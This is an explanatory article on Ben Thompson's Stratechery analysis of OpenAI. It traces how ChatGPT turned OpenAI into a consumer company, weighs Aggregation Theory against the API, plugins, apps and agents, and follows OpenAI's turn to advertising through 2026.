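# Stratechery on OpenAI: Ben Thompson's analysis of ChatGPT and the turn to a consumer business

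## Why Thompson called OpenAI an accidental consumer company

Stratechery is a subscription newsletter on the business strategy of technology companies. Its author, Ben Thompson, previously worked on strategy, developer relations and marketing at Apple, Microsoft and Automattic, according to 25iq's *Business Lessons from Ben Thompson of Stratechery* (2017). He began publishing in 2013 and for many years ran the newsletter alone from Taiwan. In *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*, recorded in January 2026, Thompson described a weekly routine of three pieces, an interview and three podcasts, with subscribers in about 200 countries. Subscribers pay him directly, and he sells no advertising, though he often recommends it to others.

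OpenAI began as a research lab with no product and no plan for one. It released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and the following March Thompson wrote that the chatbot had accidentally turned the lab into a consumer technology company. Two years later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he told Altman that this was "the golden key" to much of what had happened at the company since. His argument relies on a general theory of internet businesses that he had developed long before ChatGPT.

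### How an Aggregator gains power

Thompson published the theory in 2015, in Stratechery's *Aggregation Theory*. He divides any consumer market into suppliers, distributors and users, and holds that a company earns outsize profits by either monopolising one of these groups or integrating two of them. Before the internet, distributors integrated with suppliers. A newspaper, for example, produced articles, controlled delivery in its region and collected the advertising money. Users far outnumbered suppliers and every transaction with them cost money, so a distributor gained more leverage by integrating with a few suppliers than by trying to win over many users.

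The internet removed both obstacles. A digital good costs nothing to deliver, and software can open accounts and take payments without staff. A distributor can therefore deal directly with users anywhere, and it wins them by offering the product they like best. Suppliers follow the users. More suppliers make the product better, which attracts more users. Suppliers who dislike the company's terms then have few other ways to reach the same people. Thompson calls such a company an Aggregator.

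Google is Thompson's standard example. Publishers used to sell articles bundled into a publication, but Google sent readers straight to individual pages. It did not write those pages or pay for them, since the web already existed, and it could serve anyone in the world from the day it launched. People used it because it found things better than its rivals did. Their clicks helped Google rank later searches, and advertisers bid for space in automatic auctions, so each additional user or advertiser cost the company very little.

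An Aggregator differs from a platform, on which other companies build their own products. Thompson explained the difference most clearly in 2020, in a reply to the legal scholar Tim Wu, who had criticised the theory. Thompson wrote that a Windows application cannot exist without Windows, whereas anyone can reach a website without Google by typing in its address. A platform is essential to the companies that build on it, while an Aggregator is only convenient and keeps its power as long as users keep choosing it.

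In the same reply he repeated a stricter definition from 2017. An Aggregator has a direct relationship with its users, and serving one more user costs it nothing. Its users also attract suppliers, who attract more users, so winning each new customer gets cheaper as the company grows. Amazon's shop doesn't meet the definition because storing and shipping goods for each customer costs money.

Wu had asked why, if the best product wins, Google paid Apple billions to be the default search engine on its devices. Thompson conceded that defaults matter, and estimated that losing a quarter of the searches on Apple devices would cost Google $6.7 billion in American revenue. But he maintained that the payments added to a dominance Google had already won. That is a reasonable reading of Google's history, though it means accepting that many people use whichever search engine comes with their phone. ChatGPT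 was a cleaner test of whether the best product wins, because it found its first users with no default placement and no phone app.

### The post of March 2023

Stratechery's *The Accidental Consumer Tech Company; ChatGPT, Meta, and Product-Market Fit* appeared four months after ChatGPT's release and a few days after OpenAI launched plugins, which connected the chatbot to outside services such as Expedia and OpenTable. Thompson starts with how OpenAI had expected to make money, which was most obviously through its API (application programming interface), a paid service that let other companies use its models in their software. Then ChatGPT passed 100 million users within weeks, the fastest growth of any consumer app until then, and OpenAI became a consumer company "whether they intended to or not".

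The Korean journalist 문 (2026) reports in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* that ChatGPT had a million sign-ups five days after launch but took a year to reach 100 million *weekly* users, so Thompson's figure must rest on a looser count. Even so, OpenAI, which had been selling developers access to its models, had a mass audience before it had an app.

To explain why this change was so difficult for OpenAI, Thompson returned to an October 2022 conversation with the investor Nat Friedman, formerly of GitHub. Friedman had expected many new products built on AI models but found very few. He blamed startups that copied OpenAI and presented themselves as research labs, where status comes from publications and citations rather than customers. Thompson thought this described OpenAI's own culture, and he saw the plugins as the first sign that OpenAI had accepted that it was now a consumer company.

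He then discussed a well-known essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen on "product-market fit", which means being in a good market with a product that can satisfy it. Andreessen thought the market mattered most, because demand from lots of real customers drives a startup to produce something they want. He acknowledged that a rare product is so transformative that it creates its own market, citing the software company VMware as an example, but he advised against counting on this.

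Thompson thought OpenAI had done exactly that, and he amended the rule. He wrote that the product matters most for consumer technology companies of any consequence. He reasoned that these companies need enormous numbers of customers and cannot afford to win them over one at a time, so they have to grow by word of mouth or by network effects, where a service becomes more useful to each person as others join. Thompson admitted that ChatGPT had hardly any network effects beyond the feedback its users gave it, but it had an extraordinary amount of word of mouth because it was good. On this account, OpenAI's researchers built the chatbot first, and the market of users it attracted then gave them the ambition to run a consumer company.

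Altman's recollections in the Stratechery interview fit the amendment quite well. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI first sold through its API, had found a real market only in copywriting. A closely related model, tuned for conversation and placed behind a chat box, drew millions of users. Thompson's first reaction, which Gruber (2022) quoted that December, was that ChatGPT had spread because it was easy to use and free, even though he thought the underlying model was two years old. So "product" here has to include the chat window and the price. Word of mouth brought users cheaply, but OpenAI paid for the computing behind every free answer.

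ChatGPT reminded Thompson most of early Google, which was so much better than anything else that it didn't matter that a couple of university students had built it. People found a way to use ChatGPT too, whether or not it had an app. Thompson went on to call ChatGPT an Aggregator, with the plugins as the beginnings of its supply. He could imagine OpenAI auctioning the default spot in a category like travel, and he thought the company should stop using scarce chips on its API.

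The post claims more here than the evidence supports. By Thompson's own 2017 definition, a business that creates its value in-house is generally not an Aggregator, and OpenAI produced ChatGPT's answers itself, whereas Google sent people to other people's pages. ChatGPT had the demand of an Aggregator, but most of its expected suppliers had not yet arrived. It had eleven plugins in March 2023, and a user could load three at a time.

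The condition about cost is even shakier. Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, argued in January 2025 that models that compute for longer to give better answers had brought back marginal costs and ended the era of Aggregation Theory. Thompson replied in April 2026, in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, that a company that owns chips will run them anyway, so the real cost of serving a free user is the lost chance to serve a paying customer with the same chips. He still bet on control of demand, but he granted that AI companies can't currently assume they can serve everyone. Interconnects' *Where inference-time scaling pushes the market for AI companies* is more optimistic and forecasts that an average ChatGPT query will eventually cost almost nothing and that advertising will make the service very profitable.

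### How much of it was an accident

OpenAI built the chatbot deliberately. Altman told Thompson that the company had talked about building one even before it opened its API, but had held off because the models were not good enough. Then developers started chatting with the models in the Playground, a page meant for testing them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 around August 2022 and intended to launch a chat product with it. Altman came to think that a new interface and a far stronger model together would be too much for the public, so he proposed releasing the interface first, on the older GPT-3.5. Most of his colleagues opposed this because they had grown used to GPT-4 and expected GPT-3.5 to impress nobody. Altman went ahead anyway, releasing it as a "research preview", and settled on the name ChatGPT a day or less before the launch.

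OpenAI had not planned for ChatGPT to become so popular. Altman says he expected it to do well, but not nearly that well. A surge of users broke the servers each day. When traffic fell at night, people at the company decided that the moment had passed, but the next day's peak was higher. By the fifth day Altman, who had watched Airbnb, Dropbox and other startups take off while he was at the startup investor Y Combinator, thought he knew what would happen next. He told the staff that a "crazy opportunity" had come their way. As he remembers it, OpenAI went from barely a company to a big one within six months. Launching with a weaker model than GPT-4 helped, because GPT-4 would have drawn even more users to servers that were already failing.

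Altman was recalling events from more than two years earlier, and Thompson, who was interviewing him, had a thesis that depended on the answer. The account also flatters Altman's foresight, but his admission that most of the lab misjudged its own product is less convenient for him and easier to believe. When Thompson suggested that nobody had imagined anything like ChatGPT when OpenAI and Microsoft became partners in 2019, Altman agreed that no one then expected a giant consumer company. "Accidental" seems a fair word for ChatGPT's scale and for the company OpenAI had to build quickly to cope with it, but it fits the chatbot itself poorly, since OpenAI had wanted to make one for years.

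Thompson also links the departures of several well-known OpenAI employees to its becoming a consumer company. He suggested to Altman that no one there had signed up for a consumer product company, since anybody who wanted to work at Facebook could have gone to Facebook. Speaking for himself, Altman said he had wanted to run a lab that would work out how to build AGI, or artificial general intelligence, and "did not think [he] was signing up" to run a big consumer internet company. He did not confirm that others had left for this reason, and Thompson cited no departing employee who said so, so the explanation remains a guess, though a sensible one.

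### A billion users or the best model

Thompson also asked Altman which would be worth more in five years, a site with a billion daily users and no need to acquire customers or the state-of-the-art model. Altman replied, "The 1-billion user site I think." He compared AGI to the transistor, which spread into everything, became cheap and gave no company a lasting edge. He expected all but the most advanced models to become commodities soon.

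Altman still named the best research and models as one of three places where value would lie, along with the giant internet company and the cheapest supply of computing. A few minutes later, he and Thompson discussed DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose chatbot had recently attracted wide public interest. Altman attributed that interest to a frontier model in a free tier and a visible chain of reasoning, and said it had changed his mind about what OpenAI should give free users. The popular site and the leading model in Thompson's question are therefore hard to separate, because word of mouth can also lead users to a rival, and the site needs a model at least close to the best to keep them.

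Thompson has gone further than Altman. He used to argue that OpenAI could stop making models altogether and still be among the most valuable companies in the world because of ChatGPT. By January 2026, he was saying this had definitely been true in 2023 and 2024, provided that OpenAI built a business around ChatGPT's audience.

The audience has kept growing. OpenAI reported about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, including business seats, at a press briefing on 2 December 2026, according to Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. Growth had stalled for a time before that. The target was to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, but 문 dates the milestone to July 2026. The count may also be too high because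 a person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, which OpenAI acknowledges in its own research, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. The figure also covers weekly users, whereas Thompson had asked about daily ones.

Thompson has become less sure how much ChatGPT's users are worth to OpenAI. In the April 2026 Stratechery article, he wrote that he had long counted them as a big advantage, but had assumed OpenAI could make good money from them. Until it does, he conceded, they take up attention and chips that business customers would pay for.

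## Whether OpenAI should serve consumers, developers or both

In 2023 Thompson had the opposite worry, that outside developers were using up chips that ChatGPT's users needed. Stratechery's *The Accidental Consumer Tech Company* ends with his advice on the API. He argued that it had no connection to ChatGPT and that its requests occupied processors that could have made ChatGPT better. Companies that build on an API also expect it to keep working for years, so OpenAI would have to spend staff time supporting old versions.

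OpenAI had just tried to retire Codex, an early coding model, but Altman kept it available to researchers after an outcry. Thompson thought the company should have gone further and shut the whole API. He doubted that it would, so he gave startups the milder advice to consider building on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, instead. Microsoft had built its monopoly on supporting APIs forever, and he expected it to be eager for another generation of companies that depended on it.

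With enough chips, the API would no longer slow ChatGPT down, but it would still take up the company's attention. Thompson pressed Altman on this in March 2025, when OpenAI had just released a new API and promised to maintain the old one. Thompson asked when this would become a distraction from a "Facebook-level opportunity".

Altman told Stratechery that he didn't think OpenAI could succeed at just one thing. He wanted three or four products on the scale of ChatGPT, sold in a single subscription, and a sign-in that people could use on other companies' services. Users would take their credits, their customised model and what the AI had learned about them to those services. Other companies would connect through the API, so Altman's plan made the API part of the consumer business.

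Thompson answered that it is hard to be both a platform and an Aggregator. Facebook had wanted to be a platform until smartphones forced it to settle for a content network with advertising, which turned out to be a stronger position. Altman replied that he meant a platform closer to Google, whose sign-in people use across the web, than to an operating system, and that OpenAI's version would be optional. He also admitted that the number of things OpenAI had to do well was among the most daunting parts of the job.

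### Plugins, GPTs and automatic tools

Meanwhile, OpenAI had been trying to bring other companies' services into ChatGPT. It introduced plugins in March 2023, but a user had to find the right one in a store, select it before starting a conversation and then wait while ChatGPT and the provider produced an answer. Thompson admired the concept because a language model is intuitive but unreliable at arithmetic, while an ordinary program such as the calculating service Wolfram|Alpha follows instructions exactly, so each could make up for the other's weaknesses. But he called the interface "terrible" in Stratechery's *The OpenAI Keynote*, written after the company's first developer conference in November 2023.

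At that conference, DevDay, OpenAI folded plugins into GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, extra knowledge and ability to take actions. Their makers can publish them for others to use. Somebody who wanted a poster could now open Canva's GPT from the sidebar instead of enabling Canva's plugin and restarting the chat. Thompson thought this was a more sensible time to choose a tool, though users still had to know which one to pick. He also expected GPTs to be faster and better suited to a store.

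Thompson was more impressed by a change that Altman had presented as secondary. Users had previously had to choose from a menu before ChatGPT would browse the web, analyse data or generate an image, but now ChatGPT selected the function automatically. Thompson saw these functions as effectively plugins, and argued that ChatGPT should also call outside services automatically, such as Wolfram|Alpha when a conversation turned to maths. He called this a "Universal Interface", and thought the plugin idea would not catch on without it.

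Thompson expected the approach to be difficult, since OpenAI would have to train the model to recognise when each tool was useful, and he wondered whether it was a dead end. In one demonstration, OpenAI's software wrote a small program to work out one traveller's share of a Paris Airbnb plus flights. A model that can write whatever tool it needs has less need for other people's tools, and Thompson thought the history of computing favoured this kind of brute force.

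In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, from October 2025, Altman agreed that plugins "didn't work", but said that GPTs got a surprising amount of use, mainly inside companies or for people's own workflows. These users repeat a task and already know which tool they want, so their use of GPTs fits Thompson's view that the general public would not go looking for tools. It also means that GPTs were less of a stopgap than Thompson had supposed.

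### Why consumers prefer integrated products

Thompson's preference for a single interface comes from an old disagreement with Clayton Christensen, the business professor known for his theory of disruption. Christensen held that an integrated product, whose maker designs all the parts together, wins while existing products are not yet good enough. Once products exceed what buyers need, modular ones assembled from standard parts can catch up. Thompson accepted this for businesses, which can list the attributes they want and compare suppliers. He thought it failed for consumers, who care about ease of use and notice when parts don't fit together smoothly. Their expectations also keep rising, so no product is ever good enough for them.

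To Thompson, ChatGPT seemed to confirm this. People used it to look up facts because it was convenient, even though it was known to make things up. They had ignored plugins because the complexity outweighed the benefit. He predicted that customers would keep asking for accuracy and outside tools while acting as if convenience mattered most. He concluded that OpenAI would probably never be a true developer company, whatever Altman had planned.

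The failure of plugins is weak evidence for so broad a claim, because they were slow and awkward, and people might respond differently to outside tools that worked well. The argument also implies, though Thompson did not develop the point in 2023, that businesses are natural customers for an API if they are happy to buy parts and assemble them. His theory gives a reason to doubt that one company can serve both consumers and businesses well, but not to expect the business market to be small.

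Thompson did see a serious weakness on the consumer side, because ChatGPT was "just an app". A user had to take out a phone and open it, and Apple and Google controlled the phones. Meta's AI might be technically worse but more useful, because people wore it in their glasses. Thompson thought OpenAI was unlikely to succeed in hardware but might be worse off without any. By October 2025 Altman was working on a device with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, but he insisted that ChatGPT also had to work on other companies' devices. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, his newsletter on the industry, wrote that OpenAI had built most of an app store while Apple and Google still owned the operating systems and the "cash register".

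### The comparison with Windows

At DevDay in October 2025, OpenAI introduced apps inside ChatGPT, which let a user use a company's app by naming it in the middle of a conversation. On stage, an OpenAI employee asked Canva for a poster for a dog-walking business and then for a pitch deck based on it. The employee also asked Zillow for homes in Pittsburgh and got an interactive map, with the option to ask further questions about it. Seven services were available that day, including Booking.com, Expedia and Spotify.

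Thompson responded the next day in *OpenAI's Windows Play*, writing that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be the operating system of the future. He chose Windows for the comparison, rather than Apple, because Apple makes devices and so could never serve everyone, which left room for Android. Microsoft's DOS, the forerunner of Windows, became the standard because corporations wanted IBM's personal computer and developers wrote programs for it. No company has IBM's position today, so Thompson argued that a new platform has to start as a hugely popular product, and that it gets developers "for free" once it has the users.

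Because ChatGPT had the users, Thompson expected other companies to build the apps and make them good enough to sell things. A company that stayed out would be invisible to ChatGPT's users.

This is hard to reconcile with the distinction between platforms and Aggregators that Thompson drew for Tim Wu in 2020. Expedia and Zillow can do without ChatGPT, so they are suppliers to an Aggregator, and OpenAI's power over them lasts only as long as people prefer to start in ChatGPT. Altman was correspondingly gentle with his partners. He told Thompson that OpenAI could have taken Zillow's listings and displayed them in ChatGPT itself, which might have been slightly easier for users but bad for Zillow. He let each partner supply its own interface and link its own accounts because he wanted other companies, especially new startups, to benefit.

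In the same article, Thompson took back part of his 2023 advice. He had told Microsoft to choose between devices and services when Windows was in decline, but OpenAI was "in pure growth mode". He argued that Microsoft would have been foolish to restrict Windows to businesses in the 1980s, even though it later retreated from the consumer market. OpenAI would eventually have to make this kind of choice, he wrote, but it had no need to do so early. He added that OpenAI's ambition was helping it attract money for its chip deals.

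When Thompson interviewed Altman that week, he said he had probably been wrong to complain about the API. Altman replied that OpenAI was getting a lot more capacity. Thompson also said he worried, reasonably, that he found the strategy coherent because he wanted to. He still believed OpenAI would have to choose between consumers and developers, but he had changed his mind about when. He was patient partly because he expected the chips to arrive, yet six months later he was writing about scarce compute again.

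### Anthropic's growth as a test

The growth of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives some idea of what OpenAI would have lost by following the original advice. eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push* put the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at an annual rate of $2.5 billion by February 2026, and reported that it was reducing OpenAI's lead with developers.

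OpenAI responded by pushing harder into the same market. In April 2026 Thompson analysed an internal OpenAI memo about taking on Anthropic in the enterprise. The analysis is for subscribers, and his public summary in *AI*, Stratechery's index of posts on the subject, gives the memo's topic but not his verdict. In May OpenAI was setting up a separate company to help businesses deploy AI, and in his summary Thompson took this as support for his thesis that AI's impact would require "top-down implementation". Altman had told him the previous October that people would use one AI tool at home and at work, as they do with Google. If managers have to introduce AI from above, a popular chatbot helps less in winning business customers than that comparison suggests.

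When Anthropic filed to go public in October, Thompson called its core business very profitable but warned that competition might eliminate all of the profits.

Even so, Thompson seems to have underestimated the size of the business market in 2023. His advice about the API holds up better, because coding agents such as Claude Code are finished products that developers use directly. OpenAI could have sold one without promising to support other companies' software for years. Nobody can know how much better ChatGPT would have become with the chips and staff that the API used.

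### Codex becomes ChatGPT

OpenAI's own coding agent, also called Codex, soon changed the consumer product. Fidji Simo, whom Altman had put in charge of products, complained in an internal memo that fragmentation was slowing the company down and lowering quality. *Wait, Chat Is Dead?* (Battelle, 2026) cites a June Financial Times report in which a senior OpenAI executive said that "chat is dead". The company planned to replace the fixed chat box with a personal agent that would use Codex to act on people's behalf.

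On 9 July OpenAI merged the two desktop apps. *After the Merger* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that the new ChatGPT app combined ordinary chat, an agent for office tasks called ChatGPT Work, and Codex, and was available on every plan, including the free one. When people who had installed Codex accepted an update, the program's name changed to ChatGPT.

The reaction to the new Mac app was harsh. In Daring Fireball's *Today’s the Day OpenAI Fucked Up the ChatGPT Mac App* (2026), John Gruber compared the old app, at 159 megabytes, with its replacement, at 1.5 gigabytes. OpenAI let people keep the old app under the name ChatGPT Classic, but two days later Gruber asked in Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2026) how anyone could get it. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) called the experience chaotic, confused and messy. Pike (2026), in *Link*, agreed that the release was clumsy but defended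 sharing code across operating systems as the least bad way to coordinate a huge team on a product that changes so fast.

Thompson asked in July whether OpenAI was abandoning the category it had pioneered. In his summary in Stratechery's *mainframes and main characters*, he wrote that the company had "refashioned Codex as the new ChatGPT". The technology writer M.G. Siegler warned more bluntly that OpenAI could cede consumers to Meta or even Apple. He thought the company clearly felt it had to fight Anthropic, and he noticed how much the new app resembled Claude's.

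The complaints fit Thompson's 2023 argument fairly closely. He had been pleased then that OpenAI removed a menu, and now it was asking people to choose between Chat, Work and Codex. But the complaints came mostly from people who write about software for a living, and eWeek reported that the phone app would stay the same under the plan, so many ChatGPT users may never have seen the new design. Codex also counts against a strict reading of Thompson's advice, since OpenAI built its new consumer agent on a tool made for developers. The ability to write programs on demand, which he had noticed at the first DevDay, had become the basis of the product.

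### Dots, Muse and the contest over agents

Meta reached consumers with an agent first. In early September 2026 it released Muse, a free personal agent that quickly became the most downloaded app in Apple's store (Battelle, 2026, *Get An Agent Who Works For You*). In *Apps, Agents, and Aggregation*, published on 28 September, the day before OpenAI's conference, Thompson argues that people will communicate with AI by message, that AI will operate computers for them, and that interfaces designed once for everybody are finished. He calls agents "the ultimate Aggregators" and thinks providing them is the biggest prize in technology.

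His reasoning goes back to 2013, when Mark Zuckerberg said that people, not apps, were the centre of the world. Thompson disagreed with both halves. He had 151 apps on his phone at the time and cared about the jobs they did. He now has 689 and rarely opens most of them. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes from the article, he writes that people never wanted apps for their own sake and will find it odd that they ever used them once an agent can do the job directly. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) summarised his position in *Muse发布仅三周，但消费级Agent趋势已无比明确*, writing that a consumer agent would be the aggregator of aggregators, standing between a person and everything they do online, and that the winner would earn astronomical returns. Thompson held this view even though Muse was three weeks old and had many shortcomings.

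OpenAI announced its entry, Dots, at DevDay on 29 September and aimed it at work. Dots are agents inside ChatGPT that remember context and keep working over time. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes a test by the journalist Casey Newton. His Dot turned down a radio appearance that clashed with his calendar and helped fill in an insurance form by finding his lease and checking city websites. Only paying customers could have a Dot, though Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market product for billions of people "someday". Zuckerberg, by contrast, planned to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions.

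At the conference, OpenAI also revived much of what Altman had described in 2025. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) reports that developers can build full apps inside ChatGPT, which lists them in a directory and recommends them automatically during conversations, so users no longer have to know which app they need. This is close to what Thompson asked for in 2023. Subscribers could also use their ChatGPT allowance in about 15 partners' apps, much like the portable credits in Altman's plan. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), OpenAI offered developers direct access to its whole weekly audience.

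Thompson covered Dots and "Sign In With ChatGPT" in a subscribers' post the next day. In the public summary, he called the product "frankly, pretty confusing" but thought it had more vision than it might seem to. He had been firmer about Meta a day earlier, writing that it had the chance to own consumer agents and that going after business customers would be "a big mistake". This is essentially the advice he gave OpenAI in 2023 and partly withdrew in 2025, applied to a company that already has billions of users and an advertising business. In the late November summary of *Agentic Commerce and Cart Construction*, he still described agent-assisted shopping as Meta's big opportunity.

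Suppliers may be harder to win over than the phrase "ultimate Aggregators" implies. Amazon blocked Muse within weeks. Thompson found this predictable and thought a deal was possible, because AI cannot easily replace Amazon's warehouses and deliveries. A company with its own customers can evidently refuse an agent's terms, at least for now. Users also have reason to be cautious, since an agent needs access to their messages, email and bank details. Battelle argues that big technology companies' agents will not really work for the people who use them.

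Only paying users could use OpenAI's own agent at first, and most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. Nonpaying users have to wait for the mass-market version that Altman promised.

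## How advertising and chip deals were to pay for ChatGPT

OpenAI used computing power to answer every question from nonpaying users, and Thompson wanted advertisers to pay for it. When he told Altman in March 2025 that serving billions of people meant advertising, Altman answered, "I hope not." He told Stratechery that subscriptions were already a great business, and that he would rather charge a lot for an automated software engineer than make "some number of dimes" from ads.

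Thompson doubted that most people would pay for software that made them more productive, even if it was obviously worth the money. Subscriptions suit what he called high-agency people, who also try every rival model. With advertising, OpenAI could earn money from everybody else, and earn more as they used ChatGPT more, without charging them more. He also thought ChatGPT had better material for advertising than Google, which had built its business on the few words people type into a search bar.

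Altman preferred an affiliate fee. OpenAI might collect about 2% when someone bought a product they had found through Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for longer investigations, but it would never take money to change a product's placement. He didn't rule out tasteful ads, but said, "I kind of just don't like ads that much." In May 2024 he had called advertising "a last resort" and its combination with AI "uniquely unsettling", according to Digital Applied (2026).

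### Why a large number of users makes a strong moat

Thompson made his fullest case in December 2025, in Stratechery's *Google, Nvidia, and OpenAI*. Google's new model, Gemini 3, had beaten OpenAI's best on many benchmarks, and Google had begun selling its AI chips, TPUs, in competition with Nvidia. Thompson asked what moats, or defenses against rivals, OpenAI and Nvidia would have if they no longer had the best product.

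Thompson thought the strength of a moat depends more on the number of separate customers than on how much it costs each one to switch, which is the usual measure. Leaving Nvidia is expensive because so much software depends on CUDA, its programming layer. But Nvidia sells to a few very large companies, and once they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips, rewriting that software becomes worthwhile, and a single chief executive can order it. The same companies had already rewritten low-level software to use AMD's processors as well as Intel's.

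Developers who use OpenAI's API are harder for Google to win over, because it has to persuade them one app at a time. ChatGPT's consumers are harder still. About 800 million people used it every week, and Thompson wrote that a rival could change their habits only "individual by individual".

This explains why a single boardroom decision can't take away OpenAI's audience, but it doesn't show that the audience will stay. People can leave ChatGPT by opening another app, while a company that leaves Nvidia has to rewrite code. Thompson sees this freedom as a sign of strength, because billions of people could leave Google at any time and don't. But Google won them with the better product, and he was asking what would happen to OpenAI without one. Google, long the protagonist of his theory, was now its "antagonist", and he admitted that he didn't know whether a company with enough resources could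 dethrone an established Aggregator.

Google could also afford to compete with OpenAI for a long time. It had started making money from search less than two years after launching it, while ChatGPT was three years old and still had no ads, even though OpenAI had signed deals for more than a trillion dollars' worth of compute. Thompson called OpenAI's refusal to start selling ads "a dereliction of business duty".

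Thompson argued that advertising would also improve ChatGPT, because more people would use it more often and give it more feedback, and information about what they bought would help it understand them. The increase in use is plausible, since OpenAI was giving most users a worse service than its subscribers got. But using purchase information this way is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later promise that ads would not influence answers. If ChatGPT adjusted its answers to what someone bought after seeing an ad, many users would think OpenAI had broken that promise.

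### What a free user might be worth

Thompson argued that there is no ceiling on what a company can earn from users who pay nothing. To compare this with subscriptions, suppose 5% of 800 million users pay $20 a month. Those 40 million subscribers bring in $9.6 billion a year, and OpenAI can increase that only by persuading more people to pay or by raising the price and losing some subscribers.

If advertisers spent $10 a year on each of the other 760 million users, who pay nothing, that would add $7.6 billion in annual revenue. At $50 each, it would add $38 billion. Revenue from these users would be limited by what an ad is worth to the advertiser, which depends on whether the ads sell things.

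### Advertising arrives in ChatGPT

By October 2025 Altman was warming to advertising. He told Stratechery that he had bought things he would never have found without Instagram's ads, though he had otherwise thought of internet advertising as "sort of like a tax". OpenAI had also tried something close to his affiliate fee. Mobile Dev Memo's *Affiliate links, personalized ads, and chatbot revenue optimization* explains that Instant Checkout let people buy products inside ChatGPT and charged retailers a fixed percentage. According to Suzuki Shoten's *OpenAI Steps Back from Shopping, Leans Into Ads*, OpenAI later scaled back its plans for direct checkout while it prepared to test ads on the free and Go plans in the United States.

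When OpenAI announced the ads in January 2026, Thompson told Collison that they were "terrible". OpenAI planned to match each ad to the conversation, which he considered the easiest possible solution. OpenAI could then show an ad only when someone raised a subject that suited an advertiser. An ad that obviously matched the answer would also make people wonder whether the advertiser had influenced the answer. Thompson wanted OpenAI to build an understanding of each person, as Meta does, and show them ads unrelated to their questions.

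He saw other disadvantages for OpenAI. Google could use what it learned from people's conversations with Gemini to sell ads on YouTube and in search, and might never need to put any in Gemini, while OpenAI could show ads only in ChatGPT. He also thought text was a poor setting for ads, because people looking for information are less receptive than people idly scrolling through pictures.

Meta-style advertising would create a different problem of trust. Altman had described ChatGPT as "intensely personal and private" and said that users' trust would fall "precipitously" if OpenAI gave them less than its best answer. Advertising based on their conversations might not change the answers, but it would use what people had confided to sell them things. When Collison suggested that people might find such accurate targeting weird, Thompson called this "a made-up concern" and said most people would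 rather see ads than pay. He may be right about Facebook, but people tell ChatGPT much more, so they may object more to its targeting.

OpenAI began testing ads in the US on 9 February. Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign promising that Claude would stay free of ads, and Altman called the campaign "dishonest", according to WrittenlyHub's *OpenAI Called Ads a Last Resort*. The Media Leader's *‘Impressive’ growth, but will it hit lofty targets?* reports that OpenAI brought ads to the UK in May and to more than 40 markets by the end of August. OpenAI also let advertisers buy space without going through its sales staff. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026), which reported that change, argued that the market would grow meaningfully only if AI companies convinced both advertisers and users that it was unbiased.

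OpenAI kept the approach that Thompson disliked. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets what a user wants over several messages and then runs an auction among advertisers. In October OpenAI did announce a test of visual ads, which would first appear while ChatGPT was generating an image. OpenAI said it also tried to keep ads out of sensitive conversations (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026).

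ChatGPT's audience kept growing after OpenAI introduced ads, so the ads have not driven people away in large numbers. It is harder to tell from user counts whether people trust the answers less.

### Whether the ads work

Early results were discouraging. The State of Brand, citing Adweek, reported that about 0.91% of people clicked on a ChatGPT ad, compared with roughly 6.4% for Google search. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* reports that in late August several agencies wrote on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results.

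OpenAI published more encouraging figures in October. One measurement company found that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each customer credited to ChatGPT ads than its average for paid search. Another found that ads for the wellness brand Dose produced a statistically significant increase in sales, and that 67% of the additional purchases came from new customers. OpenAI chose both examples, and the WeightWatchers figure does not prove that the ads brought in the customers credited to them. The Dose result is more persuasive because it estimates purchases that would not have happened without the ads.

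In 2026 Amazon also began buying ChatGPT ads that led to its own store, according to an e-commerce analyst cited in The Executive Brief's *Amazon buys ChatGPT ads to steer shopping back to its storefront*. In October 2025 it had stayed out of OpenAI's shopping service and blocked the company's web crawler (Evans, 2025).

In September 2026 Thompson wrote a post for subscribers about ChatGPT ads. His public summary, in Stratechery's *OpenAI*, says that they "are working" and solve Amazon's biggest problem with chatbots. Presumably the problem is that a chatbot that completes the sale comes between Amazon and its customers, whereas an ad sends them to Amazon. OpenAI can thus earn money from a powerful supplier that refuses to hand over its products, which is a real success for an Aggregator, though Amazon has given up very little.

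ChatGPT's advertising revenue has grown fast from a low base. In March it was $100 million on an annualised basis, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that the annualised figure had reached $1 billion by 31 August, with tens of thousands of advertisers using the service. In December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said it had been $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

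An annualised run rate projects revenue from a recent period over a year, so one measured after one of the biggest shopping days may overstate a year's revenue. If sales rose steadily between those dates and stay at the $3 billion pace throughout December, OpenAI will collect around $1 billion from ads in 2026. In April it had expected $2.5 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone*.

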